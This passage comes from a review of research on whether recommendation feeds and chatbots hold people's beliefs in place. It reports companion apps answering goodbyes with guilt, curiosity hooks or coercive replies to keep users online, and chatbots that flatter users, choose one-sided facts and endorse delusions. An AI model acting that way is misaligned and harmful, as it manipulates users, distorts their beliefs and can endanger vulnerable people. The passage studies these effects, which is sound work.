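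People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older than the other group and more often had degrees. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

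The explanation based on follows is plausible but incomplete. The researchers randomised feeds, not follows, so they couldn't show how much of the change in opinion the new accounts caused. Switching the algorithm off also changed what people saw. In a smaller sample of 599 participants who let the researchers record their feeds, it brought more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists. Perhaps people had simply formed opinions and saw no reason to drop them. Most opinions last for a while after the conversation that produced them, even though the conversation is no longer holding them in place.

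### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The most direct comparison is an earlier experiment by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. For three months around the 2020 American election, they moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. The samples included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

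The switch changed people's feeds a great deal. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. They also used the platforms less, but their polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly. Eckles (2023) notes in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* that time on Facebook fell by 21 per cent and that knowledge of the news fell by 0.035 standard deviations, one of the few survey effects distinguishable from zero. Eckles, a former Facebook employee, had expected effects on attitudes of no more than 0.02 standard deviations, and thought effects that small would be hard to detect in the experiments.

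This result matches what happened when people on X switched the algorithm off. It would also be expected if the algorithm affects people through the accounts they follow, because the Facebook and Instagram users had been choosing friends and accounts under the algorithm for years and kept them all.

A second Facebook experiment is harder to explain that way, because it reduced what people saw from those friends and accounts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) covered 23,377 users over the same three months. Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for a randomly chosen half of them. The share of posts they saw from such sources fell from 54 to 36 per cent, while the share from sources on the other political side rose from 21 to 28 per cent.

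None of the eight main attitude measures, which included affective polarisation, extreme views and belief in false claims, changed detectably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure, so they would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on X.

People also partly resisted the change. When they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the control group to like, comment on or share it. An ordinary engagement ranking would count those reactions in favor of showing such posts again.

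Still, more than a third of what these people saw came from like-minded sources, and most of it was not about politics. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of the typical Facebook user's feed, compared with nearly half the posts in the X experiment. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they note that an increase might have had a larger effect.

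Other experiments from the same project also found little effect. Researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds, which cut the amount of political news they saw. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that this had no significant effect on polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a trial that removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. This had no detectable effect on polarisation or knowledge.

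People who leave a platform altogether also stop seeing the accounts they follow. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Leaving Facebook reduced reported votes for Trump relative to votes for his opponent, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues see this as consistent with their explanation, but it is weak support because the effect could easily be due to chance.

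Meta helped to run all these experiments. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the work rigorous, but Iyer also quotes his complaint that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. His complaint is a good reason to want experiments like the one on X, which didn't need the platform's permission, but it isn't evidence that the Facebook results are wrong.

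### Viewers and bots on YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people were watching, so that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such recommendations change people's minds, in four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. The experiments used a website built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos.

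In the first three, each participant watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the others saw an even split. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it.

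The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced recommendations. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most differences were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

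The fourth experiment tested Tufekci's claim more directly. About 1,000 people watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had learned something, which suggests they were paying attention.

Liu and colleagues give good reason to think that twenty-three minutes is long enough to change people's minds. In comparable experiments that the journal had published over the previous decade, people typically saw the persuasive material for less than two minutes, and many of those experiments found clear effects. Liu and colleagues' own method could also detect persuasion, since moderates who started with a conservative video sometimes ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

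The experiment's short length matters more for the loop, which needs time to build up. The website based its recommendations on the last video watched, not on a stored history, so a viewer given slanted recommendations could reverse the slant by choosing one video from the other side. Ruth would need a fortnight to do the same. The experiment is good evidence that one-sided recommendations don't quickly polarise people, but it left out the viewing history and followed accounts that might keep a feed one-sided.

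Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, studied those stored histories using bots and the viewing records of real Americans. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

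The researchers did this for 125 viewing histories, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues then tested how long an old interest affects what YouTube recommends. Using 44 far-right viewing histories, they had bots watch 30 videos from each and then switch to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate content. Far-right suggestions had essentially disappeared from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch. On the homepage, a few still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history made the homepage change more slowly.

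This is encouraging for someone who gives up a subject completely, as the bots did. Even the simple loop described above would clear a feed at once if the person stopped reacting to a subject altogether. But a person with doubts usually keeps watching for a while. Ruth would still click on a video titled "Why my headaches came back" and follow the people whose recipes she cooks. Hosseinmardi and colleagues checked whether subscribing to channels altered their results in the first experiment, but not in the one about switching.

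Liu and colleagues describe research by Annie Chen and others showing that people who watch extreme channels on YouTube tend to subscribe to them already. This could mean that the recommender plays little part, or that it first led them to the channels long ago.

Other studies of YouTube's recommendations disagree. Haroon and colleagues, who used 100,000 automated accounts, argued that the recommender directs right-wing users to extreme content, though extremity increased only slightly along a chain of videos. Megan Brown and colleagues had real people follow recommendations from their own accounts and found that these leaned towards the centre-right for everyone. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 bots, reached the opposite conclusion. The results differ partly because researchers tested different versions of YouTube in different ways.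 Most of the earlier studies also ignored personalisation, according to *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube and problematic content, so they could not have detected a loop that depends on a person's history. None of this work can show whether anybody changed their mind, partly because bots have no beliefs.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. The X experiment found a change in opinions about current issues, but none in party loyalty or in hostility to the other side. Most of the Facebook and YouTube research looked for polarisation, and on that the X experiment found nothing either. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. In 2023 many Americans may still have been making up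 their minds about the Trump investigations. By October 2020 most had long since decided what they thought of Trump. (Identities aren't completely fixed, since *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a change after only ten days.)

An experiment's result also depends on whether it adds or removes the algorithm. Someone who starts using an algorithmic feed meets new people and arguments, and stopping doesn't undo that exposure. An experiment that removes the algorithm can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had a large effect years earlier. Nyhan and colleagues say they could not measure the effects of earlier Facebook use.

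But this argument shouldn't be used to dismiss every disappointing result. If followed accounts keep opinions in place, showing people much less from those accounts should loosen their opinions at least a little. Nyhan and colleagues cut this content by a third for three months and found no sign of such a change. Perhaps the cut was too small, or perhaps feeds affect people's political opinions much less than their families, neighbours and television do. Critics of social media usually give the second possibility too little weight.

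The participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds. If only Ruth gets a new feed, her sister can still send her videos from the old one. An experiment on scattered individuals therefore can't measure the effect of changing everyone's feed at once, which could be larger or smaller.

### What the experiments can show about blocked revision

Polarisation and blocked revision can each occur without the other. A person may become more extreme for reasons they would be willing to reconsider, or hold a mild opinion that they can no longer give up.

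| Evidence | Outcome measured | Does it test blocked revision? |
|---|---|---|
| X, algorithm switched on | Opinions on issues, polarisation | No, it tests whether a feed can move opinions |
| X, algorithm switched off | Opinions on issues, polarisation | Partly, since it tests whether opinions move back |
| Facebook and Instagram, chronological feed | Polarisation, knowledge | No |
| Facebook, fewer like-minded posts | Polarisation, belief in false claims | Partly, since people saw more from the other side |
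| YouTube-style website | Opinions on one policy, polarisation | No |
| YouTube bots that switch interests | Recommendations | Partly, since it tests whether other views reach the viewer |

The three partial tests point in different directions. On X, opinions didn't change when the algorithm was removed, which could mean that the feed had blocked belief revision or just that opinions tend to persist. On Facebook, people's beliefs didn't change when they saw more posts from the other political side. But those posts may not have contained any evidence, let alone evidence the readers would accept, and many were presumably about everyday topics such as holidays and children. The test with YouTube bots suggests that if a viewer changes habits completely, old interests don't shut out new material for long, at least in the sidebar.

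None of these experiments gave people good evidence against something they believed and then measured how much their belief changed. This is a large gap, because an ordinary survey can miss that a belief has become more entrenched. For example, two groups of people might, like Ruth, be 80 per cent sure that gluten causes their headaches, though only one group has spent two months with a feed full of gluten videos. A survey would find no difference between them. Suppose everyone then reads a report by a competent dietitian who found that gluten wasn't the cause. The group that didn't see the videos gives the report full weight and drops to 50 per cent. The group that did see them has learned to distrust dietitians, and drops only to 78 per cent. A researcher who relied on the survey alone would miss this 28-point effect of the feed.

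Researchers could test whether recommendation feeds hold beliefs in place by asking people what evidence would change their minds, assigning them feeds at random for a couple of months, and then showing them the evidence they had named. They would also need to record whether people kept following the same accounts, and to test some of them again after a few weeks, since someone might accept the evidence at first and later return to their earlier belief.

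## How chatbots can keep people talking and keep them convinced

Researchers have come closer to running such a test with chatbots, because people tell a chatbot what they believe. A recommender can only infer from Ruth's taps that she is interested in gluten. If she tells a chatbot such as ChatGPT that gluten gives her headaches, it writes her an individual reply to that belief. She can also say goodbye to the chatbot, which people don't do with a feed.

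### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chat logs for farewells, which an app can use to detect when someone means to stop. They found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

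The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps to test how they respond. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulated each user by writing four friendly messages, and then the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read each reply and decided whether it was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
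| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Across the first five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. About a third of these suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21 per cent), pressed the user to answer a question (20 per cent) or hinted at something the user would miss (16 per cent). In 13 per cent, the chatbot spoke as if it could stop the user from going, and a few replies ignored the goodbye.

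Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, sold no paid extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues take its clean record as a sign that replies depend on an app's purpose, but one app is weak evidence. On Character.ai, users write many of the characters themselves, so a clingy reply may come from the character rather than from a plan to keep people online.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with a plain goodbye or one of five tactics. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

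| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and it worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one. The other tactics mostly drew short, annoyed replies or polite ones. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the participants said again that they were leaving.

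This looks a lot like attention capture, since the person has said they are leaving and the reply appeals to their curiosity or good manners to delay them. But the researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave, and even the hint added less than a minute and a half on average.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The needy and coercive replies made them much more inclined to quit the app. The hint did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that tracks only complaints and cancellations would therefore tend to remove the needy and coercive replies but leave in the hint, which keeps people talking longest.

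### How training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot can also win people over through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This tendency comes at least partly from training. Developers train a model to predict text, then collect people's judgments of its answers and train a second model to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly, with a penalty that limits how far it moves from its original behaviour.

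Suppose the chatbot can either agree with Ruth about gluten or tell her that her new headaches count against the theory. If p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeable answer and β is the strength of the penalty, then in the standard version of the method, perfect training gives:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to agree with the user or not, 60 per cent of raters prefer agreement, and β is 0.2. After training, the odds of agreeing are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the chatbot agrees 88 per cent of the time. Training has turned a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency to agree, much as ten days of slightly uneven reactions filled Ruth's feed with posts about gluten.

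Developers can also cause the problem by making a chatbot friendlier, as the title of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* suggests. The researchers asked original and warmer models the same questions, with and without a mistaken opinion from the user. If a model answers correctly without the opinion but wrongly with it, the opinion must have changed the answer, since the question is the same.

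Sycophancy is hard to count because agreement isn't always a fault. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes a test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on mathematical and medical questions, which found sycophancy in 58 per cent of interactions. But the test also counted cases in which a chatbot rightly accepted a user's correction. *When the market asks no price* summarises another test, which avoids this difficulty by presenting moral conflicts from both sides. Models affirmed both sides in 48 per cent of cases. Both sides can be partly right, but a chatbot that supports whoever is asking gives users little help in judging a dispute.

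Companies sometimes act against flattery. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot conspicuously flattering. Milder flattery is harder to catch because it may look like an improvement on the usual measures.

### What flattery does to certainty and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models giving advice endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which are old by late 2026, so current rates may differ.

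The team then had 800 people recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. For some the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and for others it disapproved. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it.

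In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in written dilemmas, and the effects were larger. Telling some of them that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its influence on their judgment. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, three quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received flattery.

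The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so criticism may have caused part of the difference. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologise. Still, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is often the evidence someone in a quarrel most needs.

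Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured certainty more directly, in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, participants discussed gun control with a flattering chatbot, one that challenged them or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. According to Iyer, the flattering chatbot raised participants' certainty by about 4 percentage points and made their attitudes 2.7 points more extreme, while the challenging one made them 2.3 points less extreme. The chatbot with no special instructions didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme, perhaps because GPT-4o wasn't very sycophantic about gun control unless told to be.

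*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment that separated two parts of flattery. Some chatbots gave facts, and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore entrench an opinion without complimenting the user, by choosing which facts to mention.

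The challenging chatbot made people in these experiments less certain, so they could still change their minds. Other chatbots have weakened false beliefs too, as in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. But Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred the flattering chatbots, and saw them as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Someone who thinks this way will seldom seek out challenging chatbots, and will discount them when they disagree. The experiments did not test blocked revision, because they did not give the flattered participants good contrary evidence afterwards to see whether they would use it.

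Flattery may also affect whom people turn to for advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people. In one study, after three weeks, people using a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. If Ruth stops asking her sister for advice, she loses someone who would have told her about the soy sauce. Given a choice, most participants preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

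### A spiral that can catch a perfect reasoner

In early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant, was using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether this could happen even to a careful reasoner.

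The user in the model wants to know which of two claims is true, and hears about it only from the chatbot. In Ruth's case, suppose that gluten doesn't cause her headaches. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. Ruth states an opinion, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. If she is 80 per cent sure that gluten is to blame, she says so four times in five.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
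3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever answer best supports what she said, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it passes on one of the two facts at random.
4. Ruth updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked its fact at random. Each reply therefore multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues simulated chatbot conversations with users who began undecided, and counted how many ever became 99 per cent sure of the false claim. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, which sets how often the chatbot flatters the user. Almost no users became that sure with an impartial chatbot (π = 0), but half did with one that always flattered (π = 1), because its replies contained no information and only amplified whatever the user had said first. Even a π of 0.1 raised the rate noticeably.

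An obvious fix is to stop the chatbot from inventing facts. This helps, but a chatbot that says only true things can still choose which ones to say. If Ruth blames gluten, the chatbot can find a fact on her side unless both facts point the other way, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she says gluten is harmless, she hears a fact against gluten only when both facts are against it, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. When her confidence in the false belief is q, the chance that the next fact supports it is:

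0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

| Ruth's confidence in the false belief | Impartial chatbot | Flatterer that tells only truths | Flatterer that invents facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 54% | 80% |
| 95% | 40% | 62% | 95% |

With the truthful flatterer, once Ruth is more than about 71 per cent sure of the false belief, each reply is more likely to strengthen it than to weaken it. Her growing confidence then makes the next reply even more one-sided. Below that level, the facts tend to lead her back to the truth. A short run of bad luck can take someone who starts undecided past that level, and Ruth is already above it at 80 per cent.

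Another fix is to warn users. The informed users in the model know exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but have to work out how sycophantic theirs is. Far fewer of them spiral, though the rate is still higher than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, the rate falls because heavy flattery is easy to spot. Some users still spiral when both fixes are used together. For informed users, a sycophantic chatbot that says only true things is more dangerous than one that makes things up, probably because flattery is harder to detect when it relies on selected truths.

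Bayes' rule limits how often this can happen. If an informed user starts with accurate probabilities for the kind of chatbot she is facing, she will become 99 per cent sure of the false claim in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over all the chatbots she might be facing. Chandra and colleagues point out that even very small rates matter when a billion people use chatbots. But their most striking result, in which half the users spiral, depends on users who calculate perfectly while wrongly assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

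The model also assumes that users get information only from the chatbot. In reality, Ruth could visit a dietitian and learn a fact that no chatbot had picked to please her. Chandra and colleagues take π to be 50 to 70 per cent for real chatbots, but this estimate comes from the same test that counted justified corrections as sycophancy, so the true figure may well be lower. Real people, on the other hand, reason worse than the model's users. Torres, for example, kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

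### What the clinical reports can show

Chandra and colleagues report that a group called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and they cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, mention a clinical study of twenty cases and an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or hundreds of thousands of people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These signs aren't diagnoses, however, and some people in any population that large would be unwell without a chatbot. The estimate also doesn't show whether users' distress began before or after they started using the chatbot.

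Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, cite an analysis of chat logs from users who had suffered harm, in which more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. *Characterizing the spiral* cites a finding that when chatbots endorsed users' delusions, the conversations tended to continue for longer. If the endorsements prolonged the conversations, the same replies were holding people's attention and protecting their false beliefs. But someone sinking into a delusion may also talk for hours and raise it constantly, which gives the chatbot more chances to endorse it. Telling these explanations apart would require similar logs from users who weren't harmed.

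A simulation in *Technological folie à deux* illustrates how a user's suspicions and a chatbot's replies might reinforce each other. It begins with a user who wonders whether colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose, and the paranoia grows as the conversation continues. A program played both the user and the chatbot, so the simulation shows that this pattern is possible but not how often it happens to people.

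Many of the people in the reported cases were lonely or distressed, or had a psychiatric history. Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that this can't fully explain the cases, because the conversations follow such a similar pattern. They suggest that users come to feel that leaving would break off a relationship, even though nobody is on the other side. Yet they describe the chatbot as a setting in which existing vulnerabilities can grow, not as the main cause of psychosis, and the case reports don't seem to support a much stronger claim.

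The same warmth helps some people. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, cite studies in which companion chatbots supported isolated users and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students. They argue that making every chatbot colder would remove this support and might drive lonely people to less carefully designed products. It might also fail to prevent harm, since a cool reply that goes along with a delusion can do the same harm as a warm one. They think developers should watch how a conversation develops, because each message can look harmless on its own.

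### Letting a chatbot form and keep a belief

A chatbot can also shape a user's new beliefs. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief. It compares this with storing a password on a computer to save the effort of remembering it. Unlike a password, a belief also affects how a person reasons and acts.

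They set three conditions: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the AI presented it, then acts on it, and continues to be guided by it after the conversation. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to seem and feel like a Waitrose sort of person, though their own values might have led them to a cheaper shop.

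This is a conjecture about how people may form beliefs, and the example is hypothetical. The definition also doesn't clearly separate chatbots from other advisers. Guingrich and colleagues say that a human witness passes on a belief, whereas an AI generates one that the user wouldn't have reached alone. But a doctor who examines a patient and suggests a diagnosis can also generate a belief that the patient wouldn't have reached alone.

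Offloading a belief to a chatbot doesn't necessarily make it hard to give up. Someone who avoids gluten only because a chatbot advised it might drop the diet as soon as the chatbot advised the opposite. The danger is that they may never learn the reasons for the advice. Ruth remembers that her headaches eased when she gave up bread, so she noticed when they came back. Someone who remembers only the advice wouldn't know what to look out for. Guingrich and colleagues also worry that, because millions of people rely on a few chatbots, an update to one could move many people's beliefs in the same direction at once.

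### When users and models learn from each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn people's beliefs from training data and repeat them to users, who become more confident in those beliefs and supply the next round of data. They suggest that a whole population could eventually settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence hardly changes.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. The people make their own noisy measurements, and they also learn from the AI, which learns from them. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its view already includes theirs, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, the group locks in when:

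(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Each round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies confidence by the left side. With 100 people and both levels of trust at 0.11, the left side is 1.21, so ten trips multiply the recycled confidence by almost seven, and it soon outweighs any new measurements. With both levels at 0.09, the left side is 0.81, so the recycled confidence fades and the group finds the right answer.

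The proof shows only that above the threshold the group will never settle on exactly the right value. A group that locks in after many good measurements could still end up very close. The model also holds trust fixed, while real people can check facts elsewhere and stop trusting a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such forces work against lock-in.

They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people who consulted an authority on questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. The authority only summarized the group's own views. After 200 rounds on one topic, a divided group had almost completely converged. The simulated people were told to trust the authority, so the simulation shows only how lock-in could happen.

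The only evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but messages are only indirect evidence of people's beliefs. A new version that was better at programming, for example, might attract more programmers, whose questions would resemble one another even if nobody had changed their mind. In some cases the range grew over time, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models.

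## Interface features that hold people, and the designs proposed instead

Like companion chatbots, the travel site Booking.com makes it awkward to leave. Customers who try to delete their accounts see a box that reads, "Is this goodbye?" Interface researchers have catalogued dozens of features that keep people on a site or bring them back to it, and have built and tested alternatives to some.

### Two catalogues of features

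*Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (Monge Roffarello and colleagues, 2023) reviews 43 papers on how particular designs affect people's time and attention, and identifies eleven "attention capture damaging patterns". It defines these as patterns that designers use to exploit psychological vulnerabilities and capture attention. Users often lose track of their goals and of the time, feel less in control, and later feel regret.

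| Pattern | How it works | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | More content loads as the user nears the bottom | 16 |
| Neverending autoplay | The next video starts by itself, and the off switch is hard to find or missing | 14 |
| Disguised ads and recommendations | Advertisements and suggested posts look like ordinary posts | 14 |
| Guilty pleasure recommendations | Personal suggestions appeal to each user's weaknesses | 12 |
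| Fake social notifications | Alerts imitate messages from people, or report activity unconnected with the user | 9 |
| Recapture notifications | Alerts bring back people who have left | 7 |
| Grinding | Users must repeat a task many times to earn a reward | 7 |
| Casino pull-to-refresh | Swiping down reloads the page, which may or may not bring something good | 6 |
| Attentional roach motel | Joining is easy, but logging out or deleting an account is hard | 6 |
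| Playing by appointment | Users lose points or progress unless they return at set times | 5 |
| Time fog | The screen hides how much time has passed | 1 |

The counts reflect only what researchers have chosen to write about, so a high count doesn't mean a strong effect. The reviewers class disguised ads, fake social notifications, the roach motel and time fog as deceptive, and the other seven patterns as seductive. They think deception is easier to regulate because people sometimes want to be tempted but rarely want to be tricked. They compare this with public health, where most people accept rules against lead in water but many object to taxes on fizzy drinks.

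In *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for such designs on 17 services, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. They opened accounts as a 17-year-old girl, used the main features, stayed away for a week to see which messages the services would send to bring her back, and then deleted the accounts.

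The researchers found 63 designs and sorted them into four strategies. Pressuring designs make people feel they ought to do something, such as congratulate a colleague on LinkedIn. Enticing designs offer rewards or arouse curiosity, as with "See who's viewed your profile". Trapping designs make it hard to leave. Logging out of TikTok, for example, took five steps, and the researchers needed a search engine to find out how. Lulling designs, such as autoplay and endless feeds, make it effortless to stay.

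The team counted 583 instances, 334 in apps and 249 on websites. Of those in apps, 34 per cent pressured people, 28 per cent lulled them, 20 per cent enticed them and 18 per cent trapped them. TikTok's app had 36 instances and Apple's App Store had 9. Social media apps averaged 27.5, nearly twice as many as shopping apps.

These features often work together. On LinkedIn, a user who taps a red badge sees a suggestion to congratulate a colleague, and then a message that LinkedIn has already written. The user can send it with one tap, and the colleague then has a badge to clear.

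But the totals count an endless feed the same as a row of suggested emojis. They can't show that TikTok holds people four times as strongly as the App Store, or that removing any one feature would help. Finding that out requires trials that change a feature and record what people do.

### Endless feeds and stopping points

The remedy usually proposed for an endless feed is a stopping point, such as a break between pages or a message that users have seen everything new.

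Some invented numbers show how much a stopping point might do. Suppose that after each video Ruth watches another with a probability of 0.95, so that she watches 20 on average. The app then adds a break after every ten videos, and she carries on past it only half the time. Her average becomes:

(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.95⁹ × 0.5) ≈ 8.03 ÷ 0.685 ≈ 11.7 videos

The first part is the number of videos she watches per page, and the second allows for the chance that she reaches the break and continues. The break helps only while it makes her decide whether to continue. If she gets used to it and taps through nine times in ten, her average climbs back to 18.5.

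*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) compared reminding Facebook users of their goals with removing their newsfeed. Average daily scrolling fell by 42 per cent with the reminders and by 73 per cent without the feed. The smaller drop is more interesting, because people who got reminders still had the feed, while the others had much less to scroll through. Participants in both groups also said they used Facebook more for deliberate purposes, such as messaging people. Each group had only about fifteen people, so the percentages could be quite inaccurate.

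A stopping point can also change how people feel without reducing the time they spend in an app. Dong and colleagues describe a test of Chirp, an experimental app for reading Twitter. Feed filters and a marker showing that users had reached the end of the new posts made people feel more in control, while a usage dashboard and prompts to close the app did not. People spent about as long on Twitter whichever features they had.

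### Autoplay

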